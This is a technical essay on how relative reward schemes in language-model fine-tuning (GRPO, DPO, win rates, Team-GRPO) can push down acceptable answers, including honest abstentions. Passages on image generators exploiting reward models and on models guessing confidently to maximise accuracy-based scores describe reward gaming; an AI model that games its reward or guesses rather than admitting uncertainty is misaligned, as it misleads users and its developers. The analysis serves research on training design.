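# When relative rewards punish acceptable behavior and what that teaches a policy

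## How comparisons between outputs train a policy

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further by scoring its answers. Several of the most widely used methods compare each answer's score with the scores of other answers. Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. The model generates four answers, and a grader marks them out of ten, with five as the pass mark. If the marks are 9, 8, 7 and 6, all four answers are good enough, but a method that compares each mark with the average, 7.5, will push the model away from the last two. If the marks are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the same method will push the model toward the first two, even though both failed.

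Over many prompts, this pressure could make a policy less likely to give answers that developers want, such as an honest "I don't know" or a safe refusal, if those answers tend to lose to flashier ones. Economists study similar structures called tournaments, in which workers' pay depends on their rank. How much this pressure affects language models depends on the details of their training.

### The policy gradient

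Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores, has a name for a model seen this way: a policy. The score of an output is its reward. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the main family of training methods to a single shape, the policy-gradient update:

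change in θ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an output sampled from the model, π(y | x) is the probability of that output, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. A is a single number, and it is the only information about the quality of y that the update uses. If A is positive, the parameters move in that direction. If A is negative, they move the opposite way and y becomes less likely. If A is zero, y contributes nothing to the update.

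The simplest choice for A is the reward itself, but this makes training noisy because each update is estimated from a small sample of the outputs the model could produce. To reduce the noise, training methods usually subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt. The difference is called the advantage, and it replaces the raw reward as A. If the baseline does not depend on the output being scored, subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update, though this guarantee has conditions.

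The grader's marks for the rice answers are absolute rewards because each depends only on the prompt and the answer. A relative reward depends on how the answer compares with others, as when a judge reports only which of two answers won. Subtracting a group average turns absolute rewards into relative advantages. This changes less than making the reward itself relative, and the two can affect the training objective differently.

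### Group Relative Policy Optimization

For some years, the standard way to get the baseline was to train a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. A critic is typically about as large as the policy and uses a comparable amount of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward of several outputs sampled for the same prompt. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on models for mobile networks, describes GRPO as the de facto choice for training models to reason.

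1. Sample a group of outputs from the current policy. Shao and colleagues drew 64 per question.
2. Score every output, either with a trained reward model or with a rule such as checking the final answer.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. In the original version, divide the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread.
5. Assign the resulting advantage to every token (word or word fragment) of the output, and update the policy.

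In the last step, training limits how much one batch can change an output's probability and penalizes the model for drifting from a fixed reference copy of itself. Here is the arithmetic for the rice answers.

| Answer | Mark | Mark minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +1.5 | +1.34 |
| B | 8 | +0.5 | +0.45 |
| C | 7 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| D | 6 | −1.5 | −1.34 |

Both columns of advantages sum to zero because deviations from a mean always cancel. So unless every reward in a group is the same, at least one output gets a negative advantage, however good the outputs are. At least one also gets a positive advantage, even if every output is a failure.

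When all the rewards for a prompt tie, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few processors, calls this "advantage collapse" and treats it as a fault to repair. A tie does not penalize acceptable answers, though. If the grader gives 1 to every answer that meets the standard and 0 to the rest, no acceptable answer can fall below the mean, because the mean cannot exceed 1. When every reward is zero, Verma's remedy is partial credit. This restores a signal, but if it also gives different scores to answers when all of them pass, some of those answers will fall below the mean.

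Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse when the marks are close. Marks of 7.53, 7.51, 7.49 and 7.47 produce the same advantages as those in the last column of the table, so a difference that no user would notice pushes answer D down as hard as a gap of three whole marks. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, state more generally that adding a constant to every reward, or rescaling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. In a group of two, the higher-scoring output gets +1 and the lower gets −1, whatever the gap between them.

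A common variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it does so to avoid a biased estimate of the gradient. The near-tied answers then receive advantages of at most 0.03 in size. Lambert points out a drawback, which is that the division also amplifies rare successes on hard prompts. If one output in 64 is correct and correctness earns 1, its advantage is about 7.9 with the division and 0.98 without. The advantages keep the same signs and still sum to zero without the division, so Dr. GRPO weakens the push on acceptable answers but doesn't remove it.

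A negative advantage pushes an output's probability down, but the probability can still rise because all outputs share the same parameters. If answer C has a negative advantage but uses nearly the same words as answer A, the update that raises A's probability may raise C's too.

### Preference pairs and the missing zero point

Many tasks have no reliable numerical score, so developers collect people's choices between outputs instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing a game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to choose. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a network that scores clips to match the contractors' choices as closely as possible, and trained the policy on those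 scores.

The link between choices and scores was the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. It gives each output a score r and sets the probability that the first of two outputs wins at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Now add the same constant c to both scores. Every term in the fraction gains a factor exp(c), the factors cancel, and the probability is what it was. Scores of 2 and 1 imply that the first output wins 73% of the time, and so do scores of −4 and −5. An excellent answer paired with a good one can therefore leave the same trace in the data as a harmful answer paired with a worse one.

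Such a model gives definite scores only after someone chooses a zero point. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets it by requiring that the scores sum to zero. This convention is sound, but it puts zero at the average of the items compared, which has no connection with the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. For language models, the zero point can also differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply identical preferences whenever their difference depends only on the prompt. A score of 3 might therefore mark a fine answer to one question and a poor answer to another. A developer who sets a single passing score for a reward model trained only on pairs is relying on information that the pairs do not contain. *From Approximation to Emergence*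 (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns for this reason against treating a raw reward-model score as an absolute utility.

Christiano and colleagues let raters declare a tie, which counted as half a win for each clip. A tie is evidence that two scores are equal, but it doesn't show whether the answers are good, because two equally dangerous answers tie as readily as two equally good ones. The plain form of the model doesn't allow ties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's limitations that it forces a strict preference, so when two answers both meet the standard, one is still recorded as the loser.

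Shao and colleagues note that GRPO suits reward models of this kind, since both work by comparing outputs for the same question. Subtracting the group mean removes any unknown constant that the reward model adds to all the scores for a prompt. It would also remove a meaningful zero point, if the reward model had one.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues went on to do without the separate reward model. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization or DPO, starts from a known result. If training maximizes reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from a reference policy π₀, then the best policy gives each output the probability π₀(y | x) · exp(r/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

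r = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible output, which is hopeless in practice. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. The missing zero point is exactly what makes DPO workable. Writing y⁺ for the preferred output and y⁻ for the rejected one, what remains is the loss

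−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

which training makes as small as it can by widening the gap between the two terms. Each update pushes the preferred output up and the rejected output down, with a weight that depends on how well the policy already orders the pair. When training starts from the reference policy the weight is one half (times β) for every pair. Once the gap inside σ has reached 3 in the right direction, the weight has fallen to about 0.05. Nowhere does the weight depend on whether the rejected output was acceptable. Rice answer C would go down if its partner in the data were A and up if its partner were D. Even the preferred output has no guarantee of rising, since, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Unintentional Unalignment*, the loss can shrink while both probabilities fall.

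### Why developers use comparisons

Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred. A rater who cannot decide whether a summary deserves a 6 or a 7 can often tell immediately which of two summaries is better. Raters also do not have to agree on what each score means.

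A group average has a different benefit: it controls for prompt difficulty. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 10% of the time and an easy one 90% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without a baseline, training reinforces a correct answer equally on both problems. With the group average as the baseline, the expected advantage is about 0.9 for a success on the hard problem, 0.1 for a success on the easy one, and −0.9 for a failure on the easy one. This concentrates the training signal on results that are surprising for the prompt, and the benefit doesn't depend on below-average outputs being bad.

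### Acceptable outputs and dispositions

An acceptable output is one that meets a stated standard, whether or not a better output exists. For the rice question, the standard might require an answer to give a storage time within official food-safety advice and add nothing dangerous. For a coding task, it might require the program to pass a fixed set of tests. The standard has to come from outside the comparison, because neither a group mean nor a Bradley-Terry score contains one. A developer who has not written it down cannot tell whether training is making acceptable outputs less likely or only bad ones.

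A disposition is a tendency that persists on new prompts. Showing that a policy has one takes much more evidence than showing that a response received a negative advantage. An update that lowers the probability of "I don't know" on one question shows a change only on that question at that moment, and later updates may reverse it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, examined how such effects develop over whole training runs. They collected the finished model's responses to held-out prompts, then measured at earlier checkpoints whether the upward and downward pushes were each moving the model toward those responses.

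In GRPO, the downward pushes did not steer the model toward any stable target and mostly offset the upward ones. In DPO, they had no clear steering effect on prompts like those in training. On related prompts from a different dataset, they pushed the model away from the final responses early in the run and toward them later, in models of both 1.7 and 2.8 billion parameters. The measure is a local approximation, and Wang and colleagues were not testing for any particular habit, such as reluctance to admit ignorance. Still, their results are evidence against inferring a disposition from the sign of an advantage. Downward pushes could still shape behavior on prompts outside the training set, so showing that training made a model less willing to abstain requires comparing its behavior before and after the run on prompts it did not train on.

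## Working out whether a comparison changes what is learned

Before starting a training run, a developer can work out much of what the training signal will do to acceptable outputs. An acceptable output can lose probability because the policy has better outputs available, because the method subtracts a group mean, or because the reward itself depends on competing outputs. All three can appear in a training log as negative advantages, but they lead to different policies and need different remedies.

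In this simplified version of the rice question, the policy again has to answer, but it has only three possible answers. The full answer gives a safe storage time and explains how to reheat the rice. The plain answer gives only the storage time, which is enough to meet the standard. The wrong answer says that the rice keeps for a month. Their rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, and their current probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Each answer has a raw score called a logit. The model converts each logit to a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the sum of the exponentiated logits. Real models compute logits token by token, but using one per answer keeps the arithmetic exact.

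### Maximizing expected reward

The policy's average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.82. Gradient ascent on that average changes each logit in proportion to

push(y) = π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

which gives +0.09 for the full answer, −0.008 for the plain one and −0.082 for the wrong one. The plain answer is acceptable and its logit still falls, because 0.8 is slightly less than 0.82.

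The average reward appears in the formula even without a group or baseline because probabilities must sum to one, so raising one answer's probability lowers the others. When answers are sampled without a baseline, each draw of the plain answer raises its own logit by 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.48. Each draw of the full answer lowers the plain answer's logit by 1 × 0.4 = 0.40, and draws of the wrong answer change nothing because their reward is zero. Weighting these changes by how often each draw occurs gives 0.4 × 0.48 − 0.5 × 0.40 = −0.008, so the plain answer's logit falls on average even though no reward is negative.

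The sign of the plain answer's push also depends on how good the policy already is. If the three probabilities were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the average reward would be 0.44 and the push would be +0.108. As training improves the policy, the average rises above 0.8 and the push turns negative. With no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the full answer ends up with all the probability. Removing the group comparison would not prevent this, so a developer who considers the full and plain answers equally satisfactory should look first at the rewards of 1 and 0.8, for instance by capping both at the same value.

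### Subtracting the group mean

GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gives output i in a group of K the advantage rᵢ minus the group's mean. The mean includes rᵢ itself, so the advantage splits into two parts:

Aᵢ = (1 − 1/K) · rᵢ − (1/K) · (sum of the other rewards)

The update multiplies Aᵢ by ∇ log π(yᵢ). The average of ∇ log π(y) over the policy's own outputs is zero, because it equals the gradient of the total probability, which is always one. If each reward depends only on the prompt and its own output, and the policy draws its outputs independently, then for a given prompt the other rewards are independent of yᵢ. The second part therefore averages to zero, leaving (1 − 1/K) times the ordinary gradient of expected reward. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof, and Vojnovic and Yun find the same factor when they derive the objective.

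For the rice answers, a group of two halves every push, to +0.045, −0.004 and −0.041, and a group of 64 leaves more than 98% of each, but neither changes the direction of any push. Subtracting the group mean also greatly reduces noise. On a simulated task of swinging up a pole, Wei and colleagues measured the variance of the gradient estimate relative to the squared length of its mean. At the starting policy, this ratio was about 70,000 without a baseline and 10 with the group mean.

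This proof supports one objection to the worry about relative scoring: a negative advantage need not be a punishment. *CoRPO* (2025) is right that the group mean measures an output against its peers and not against correctness, but with absolute rewards those comparisons average out to the update that expected reward would have produced. In a group of two, the plain answer receives −0.1 when its partner is the full answer and +0.4 when its partner is the wrong one. Averaged over partners, it receives −0.01, half of its true shortfall of 0.02. The objection holds for averages over many groups, but individual batches can still push an acceptable output the wrong way.

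*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this result. It studies pass/fail rewards and looks only at groups that contain both passes and failures, since the others produce no update. Suppose the policy solves a problem 10% of the time and training uses groups of two. Every mixed group has a mean of 0.5, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.5, although its advantage over the policy's true average is 0.9. More generally, the method underestimates the advantage of correct answers to hard prompts and penalizes wrong answers to easy prompts too little. Yang and colleagues state that the baseline is unbiased without this selection, so the two results agree. Selection also cannot change the direction of the average update on a given prompt, because the discarded groups contributed nothing to it. It can change how much that prompt counts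 relative to others, which matters if the trainer fills each batch with mixed groups only.

The proof covers a plain gradient step on a fresh batch. Wei and colleagues note that training on outputs from an older version of the policy, averaging over tokens, and using the optimizers common for language models all weaken the relationship between the estimated gradient and actual progress.

### Replacing rewards with win rates

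Now suppose a judge reports only which of two answers is better, and an answer's reward is its chance of beating a new sample from the same policy, with ties counting half. The full answer beats the plain and wrong ones and ties with itself, so its reward is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.75. The plain answer's reward is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the wrong answer's is 0.05.

| Answer | Probability | Absolute reward | Push | Win rate | Push |
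|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | 1 | +0.09 | 0.75 | +0.125 |
| Plain | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.008 | 0.3 | −0.08 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0 | −0.082 | 0.05 | −0.045 |

Win rates push the plain answer down ten times as hard as before, and harder than the wrong answer, even though the plain answer is acceptable. Ranking discards the information that the plain answer was nearly as good as the full one and far better than the wrong one. A single draw of the wrong answer still gets a more negative advantage, −0.45 against −0.2, but the plain answer is drawn four times as often. The plain answer's probability used to shrink, proportionally, about a third as fast as the wrong answer's, and with win rates it shrinks about one and a half times as fast.

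The group mean does not contribute to this. Every win is another member's loss, so the win rates in any group average exactly one half, and subtracting the mean is the same as subtracting a constant.

Without a drift penalty, training on either signal would eventually put all the probability on the full answer. With one, the two signals produce different policies. As the previous section showed, the best policy for absolute rewards multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Vojnovic and Yun show that training on comparisons leads to a policy of the same form, with the reward replaced by the win rate against answers drawn from the final policy. With the starting probabilities above and β = 0.2, absolute rewards give the full, plain and wrong answers probabilities of about 77%, 23% and 0.1%, while win rates give them about 92%, 6% and 1.3%. Compared with absolute rewards,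 win rates therefore make the acceptable plain answer about a quarter as likely and the wrong answer more than ten times as likely.

Two recent papers use rewards of this kind. In the simplest case of the method in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an output's preference scores against the rest of its group are averaged and the result is fed to GRPO. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, trained small language models for role-play by pairing up the outputs in each group. A judge compared every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the update used only pairs with the same winner both times. Dropping the inconsistent pairs keeps some acceptable outputs from being penalized on an essentially random verdict, but it does not protect a good answer that consistently loses to a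 slightly better one.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

A developer can end up training on win rates without choosing to. Even if the grader's scores are absolute, full GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which in a pair discards everything about the scores except their order. The two outputs get −1 and +1 whatever the gap, so scores of 0.80 and 0.81 are treated exactly like scores of 0 and 1. Vojnovic and Yun show that in groups of two, an output's expected advantage is its chance of beating its partner minus its chance of losing. For the plain rice answer that is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the three pushes come to +0.25, −0.16 and −0.09, exactly twice those from win rates.

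In very large groups, the standard deviation settles at a fixed value for each prompt, 0.289 for the rice question, and every push is divided by it. The plain answer gets −0.028 and the wrong one −0.284, in the same proportion as before the division. The division does change the strength of the reward relative to the drift penalty.

That change can be drastic when scores are close. Vojnovic and Yun solve for the policies at which GRPO would stop changing, leaving aside the limits it places on each step. They find that GRPO's penalty multiplies starting probabilities by 1/(1 − a/β) instead of the usual exponential, where a is the output's expected advantage relative to the policy's average. This factor grows without limit as a approaches β. Suppose a question has two answers, scored 0.80 and 0.81 and equally likely at the start, and β is 0.04, which they cite as the default in a widely used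 training library. With groups of two, their formula gives the better answer a probability of 98%. With very large groups, the probability exceeds 99.9%, because the standard deviation shrinks in step with the gap between the scores. Ordinary reward maximization with the usual penalty at the same strength would stop at 56%.

The division also changes how much each prompt counts. With pass/fail rewards and a success rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it multiplies the gradient by 2 when p is 0.5 and by about 10 when p is 0.99. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that the resulting policy maximizes an arcsine transformation of expected reward rather than expected reward itself. With pass/fail rewards the distortion is limited, because a mixed group of 16 or fewer always has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. Graded rewards have no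 such minimum. In one version of the pole task, Wei and colleagues found that groups at the 95th percentile of spread had 22 times the spread of those at the 5th early in training, and 657 times by the end. In that setting the normalized version fell behind the unnormalized one. In most of their other control tasks the two scored about the same.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found the same problem in image generation. Reward models gave nearly identical scores to similar images, the division magnified the differences, and the image generator drifted toward unnaturally dark or oversaturated pictures while its scores kept rising. They call this an "illusory advantage". They instead used each image's win rate within its group as the reward, and they report that the images followed their prompts more closely, with less exploitation of the reward model and no loss of visual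 quality. They suggest, plausibly, that this helped because a judge comparing two similar images makes fewer errors than a model scoring each alone. Win rates cannot have helped by restoring the true size of the differences. Four strictly ranked images have win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 whether they are almost indistinguishable or far apart, and after division their advantages are ±1.34 and ±0.45, just like the four rice answers in the previous section. An acceptable image can therefore still be penalized for ranking below better ones, even when the ranking is reliable.

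### Rewards that depend on the whole group

The proof that the group mean is harmless assumed that an output doesn't affect the rewards of the other outputs in its group. Many recent methods deliberately break that assumption to stop a policy from repeating itself, by adding a bonus for differing from the rest of the group or a penalty for giving the same answer. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) work out what GRPO does with such rewards in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

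They separate two quantities for each output y. Its own value is the reward it can expect for itself. Its externality is the total reward its groupmates can expect, given that y is in the group. For any reward that treats groupmates alike, the expected update follows

own value + α · externality

and methods differ, apart from the size of the step, only in the number α:

- The gradient of the group's average reward has α = +1.
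- Training with no baseline, or with one that does not depend on the group, has α = 0.
- GRPO without division by the standard deviation has α = −1/(K − 1).

The negative sign comes from the second part of the advantage in the earlier proof, where GRPO subtracts the other outputs' rewards. These rewards now depend on yᵢ, so the term no longer averages to zero. An output that raises its groupmates' rewards therefore gets a lower advantage. With absolute rewards, the externality is constant and drops out, which recovers the earlier result.

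With this α, each output's payoff is its own reward minus the average reward of the other outputs in its group, so the payoffs sum to zero across the group. Lowering every other output's reward by 0.1 increases an output's payoff as much as raising its own reward by 0.1, which is why Gao and colleagues describe GRPO as a zero-sum tournament.

Comparing rewards within a group can penalize an acceptable output even when it raises the group's average reward. Suppose two outputs in a group of three give the same answer, with quality 0.8, and the third gives a different answer with quality 0.6, which is good enough. Each also earns a bonus of 0.2 times the share of its groupmates that differ from it. The repeated answers get 0.9 each and the distinct one gets 0.8, so GRPO assigns +0.033 to each repeat and −0.067 to the distinct answer. But the other two earned a bonus only because the distinct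 answer was in the group. Without it, the group's average reward would be 0.8 instead of 0.867.

For a bonus based on pairwise differences, GRPO keeps a fraction (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of the weight that the true gradient would give it. This fraction is zero in groups of two, one third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. It never reaches one half, because α approaches 0, not +1, as groups grow. If the bonus is purely symmetric, a developer can compensate by increasing its coefficient, for example by tripling it in groups of four, but no multiplier works in groups of two. When the bonus multiplies quality, as in some published methods, retuning the coefficient generally fails at every group size. In exact calculations with graded quality, the best coefficient that Gao and colleagues tried recovered 11%, 89% and 96% of the achievable objective for groups of two, four and eight.

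Win rates are a special case because they always sum to the same total. An output's externality is therefore equal and opposite to its own value, and no change in the policy can raise the group's average win rate. Gao and colleagues label a within-group win rate "harmless alone", meaning that the group baseline does not distort it, but this label does not address how the ranking affects a good runner-up. When a developer adds a win rate to an absolute reward, GRPO inflates the win rate's share by a factor of K/(K − 1) in groups of K, which doubles it in groups of two.

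GRPO's α is negative at every group size, so it rewards outputs for making their groupmates score worse. Gao and colleagues argue that this is a problem even if the group's average reward was never the goal. A designer could reasonably want α = +1, to credit an output for everything it brings to the group, or α = 0, to credit it only for its own reward, but no one who adds a diversity bonus wants a negative α.

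### The Team-GRPO correction

The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, Team-GRPO, gives each output the advantage

A = R(group) − K/(K − 1) · R(group without this output)

where R is the total reward, recomputed for the smaller group as if the output had never been there. This equals K times the change that the output makes to the group's average reward. In the example above, the distinct answer gets 2.6 − 1.5 × 1.6 = +0.2 and each repeat gets 2.6 − 1.5 × 1.8 = −0.1. The subtracted term does not depend on the output being scored, so it averages to zero by the same argument as before, and the expected update points along the true gradient.

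For rewards built from pairwise comparisons, the correction reuses numbers the method has already computed, but a judge that scores the group as a whole requires K extra calls. In groups of two, removing one output leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the method estimates the missing term from the remaining output and the rest of the batch. In the groups of four or more that Gao and colleagues examined, Team-GRPO's updates had 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of a standard group baseline. Using more prompts per step reduces that variance but does not reduce GRPO's bias.

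Gao and colleagues first checked the theory on multiple-choice prompts, where they could read a model's probabilities directly. They set the quality of the four options at 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, added a diversity bonus, and trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model. With groups of two, GRPO put all the probability on the best option, while Team-GRPO settled at about 54%, 29%, 14% and 4%. In each of the twelve runs for which the theory had a formula, the absolute errors in the four probabilities summed to no more than 0.018.

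A more realistic test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions and answers from many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a named country, and the aim was to match that country's spread of opinion. An answer's reward was twice its share among the country's respondents, minus the fraction of groupmates that gave the same answer. After 200 steps, Gao and colleagues measured the squared distance between the model's answers and the respondents' on 510 new questions. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

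| Training method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| No group baseline | 0.131 | same expected update | same expected update |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

In groups of two, GRPO more than doubled the model's error from its level before training, as Gao and colleagues had predicted. If two outputs give the same answer, both receive the penalty, and if they differ, neither does. Either way, the penalty cancels when GRPO compares them, leaving only a reward for popular answers. By the end of training, at least 90% of the model's samples gave the same answer on 97% of the test items. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help, and the error was 0.508. Because every method trained on the same reward and the same number of outputs per step, the results are strong evidence that the baseline itself caused the collapse.

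The second test used NoveltyBench, with ten answers sampled for each of 400 open-ended prompts. The training reward multiplied quality by one plus a diversity bonus. With groups of two, the average number of distinct answers fell from 4.33 in the original model to 2.65 with GRPO and rose to 4.56 with Team-GRPO. The benchmark's utility score, which counts good answers only when they are new, fell from 4.01 to 3.44 with GRPO and rose to 4.61 with Team-GRPO. When prompted for a random prime between 1 and 50, the GRPO model output 23 in seven of ten samples. Raising the weight on diversity made GRPO's training outputs less diverse. The gap between the two methods was smaller with groups of eight, but Team-GRPO still did better. A separate language model used as a judge also ranked Team-GRPO above GRPO.

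GRPO did best on one measure, the average score of its first answer, which was 9.04, compared with 8.51 for Team-GRPO and 7.58 for the original model. A developer who needs one excellent answer per prompt might prefer GRPO, but it is worse for anyone who wants several acceptable answers to stay available. The experiments did not test whether "I don't know" or a refusal is among the answers that disappear.

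### Classifying a training signal

1. Score one output several times, each time with different groupmates, before subtracting any mean. If its score stays the same, the reward is absolute. A fixed reward for abstention passes this test, while a judge's preference between an abstention and a confident guess does not.
2. For an absolute reward, multiply each output's probability by its reward minus the policy's average. If an acceptable output comes out negative, expected-reward maximization is lowering it. Change the rewards, since removing the group mean will not help.
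3. Check whether the method divides by the standard deviation. In groups of two, this replaces absolute rewards with win rates. In larger groups it strengthens small differences relative to the drift penalty and changes the weight of each prompt.
4. For a relative reward, swap one output for another and add up the group's rewards. If the total never changes, as with win rates, the group mean is not to blame, and the ranking itself can push down good runners-up.
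5. If the total does change, as with bonuses for diversity or coverage, GRPO counts an output's help to its groupmates against it. Use Team-GRPO to train for the group's total reward, or a baseline that does not depend on the group to credit each output only with its own reward.

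## Checking how the signal treats honest uncertainty

When a language model doesn't know an answer, it can guess or abstain, for instance by replying "I don't know". If the training scheme gives a fixed reward for abstaining, a developer can predict whether the policy will learn to abstain more or less often on a given question. If the rewards come from human raters or a reward model fitted to their choices, the developer first has to find out how the scorer rates hedged answers.

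### Right-or-wrong rewards

The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. A guess with a 2% chance of being right then averages 0.02, while an abstention always gets 0. Suppose a policy abstains on a question with probability a and is right a fraction q of the time when it answers. Its average reward is (1 − a)q, so by the formula in the previous section the push on abstention is −a(1 − a)q. The push is weak when the policy is nearly always wrong, but it is never positive.

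Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that the same is true of tests. Abstaining is never the best response to a grader of this kind, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. They compare two imaginary models with the same knowledge, one that abstains whenever it is unsure and one that guesses. The guesser scores higher even though it states falsehoods. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still score an abstention below a fair answer that contained fabrications.

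*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives a real case. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. The article also tests a simple safeguard on four frontier models, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard reduced wrong answers but also accuracy, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject it.

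These arguments establish which response earns the most reward, but not that training finds it. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence that it does. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. When the model had retrieved documents to consult, it abstained on about 8% of questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, before training and about 0.2% after. Its share of right answers rose from 48.8% to 60.3%, and nearly all the remaining answers were wrong.

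### The threshold for ternary rewards

A ternary reward gives abstention a level of its own. Let wrong answers, abstentions and right answers earn w, u and r, with w < u < r, and let q be the fraction of the answered samples in a group that are right. The answered samples earn w + q(r − w) on average, so before any division by the standard deviation an abstention's advantage is

u − group mean = (share of samples that answer) · [u − w − q(r − w)]

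The bracket is negative exactly when

q > (u − w) / (r − w)

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. The number of abstentions in the group affects the size of the advantage but not its sign, and neither does the division. With rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 the threshold is 80%, and groups of eight give these results:

| Right | Wrong | Abstaining | Accuracy when answering | Group mean | Advantage of the abstention |
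|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 57% | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 86% | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.975 | −0.175 |

A rational test-taker would use the same threshold to decide when to answer. An answer with probability p of being right earns w + p(r − w) on average, which exceeds u when p is above (u − w)/(r − w). If training subtracts only the group mean, the proof in the previous section applies, and over many groups the policy's true accuracy determines whether training favors answering or abstaining. A single group can still favor the wrong choice. If the true accuracy is 70%, below the threshold, six or more of seven answers will still be right about a third of the time, and in those groups the abstention gets a negative advantage.

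Published schemes use different numbers for the same rule. Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and subtract t/(1 − t) for an error, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above t. A penalty of 9 sets this threshold at 90%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) writes the penalty as λ, which makes the threshold λ/(1 + λ), and suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, or thresholds of 50% and 99%. Giving 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error, with 1 still given for a right answer, sets the same 75% threshold as a penalty of 3.

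Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the threshold, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. There is reason to doubt that current models would adjust. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested their wording on open models and found that raising the stated reward for abstaining barely changed how often the models abstained. It also cites earlier work in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items when the stated threshold was only 10%. Putting the threshold in the reward changes the policy itself, so it doesn't rely on the model following an instruction in the prompt.

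### Whether a negative advantage is a mistake

The abstaining sample in the middle row of the table made no error. It gets a negative advantage only because the rest of the group did well. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, call this "Majoritarian Suppression" and argue that it makes models overconfident as they improve.

The arithmetic is right, but on a single question the penalty for abstaining is usually correct given the rewards. A policy that is right in 86% of its answers earns 0.86 on average by answering and 0.8 by abstaining, so answering is better. If a developer thinks 86% accuracy is too low to justify answering that question, the abstention reward was set too low. A reward above 6/7 would have given the abstention a positive advantage.

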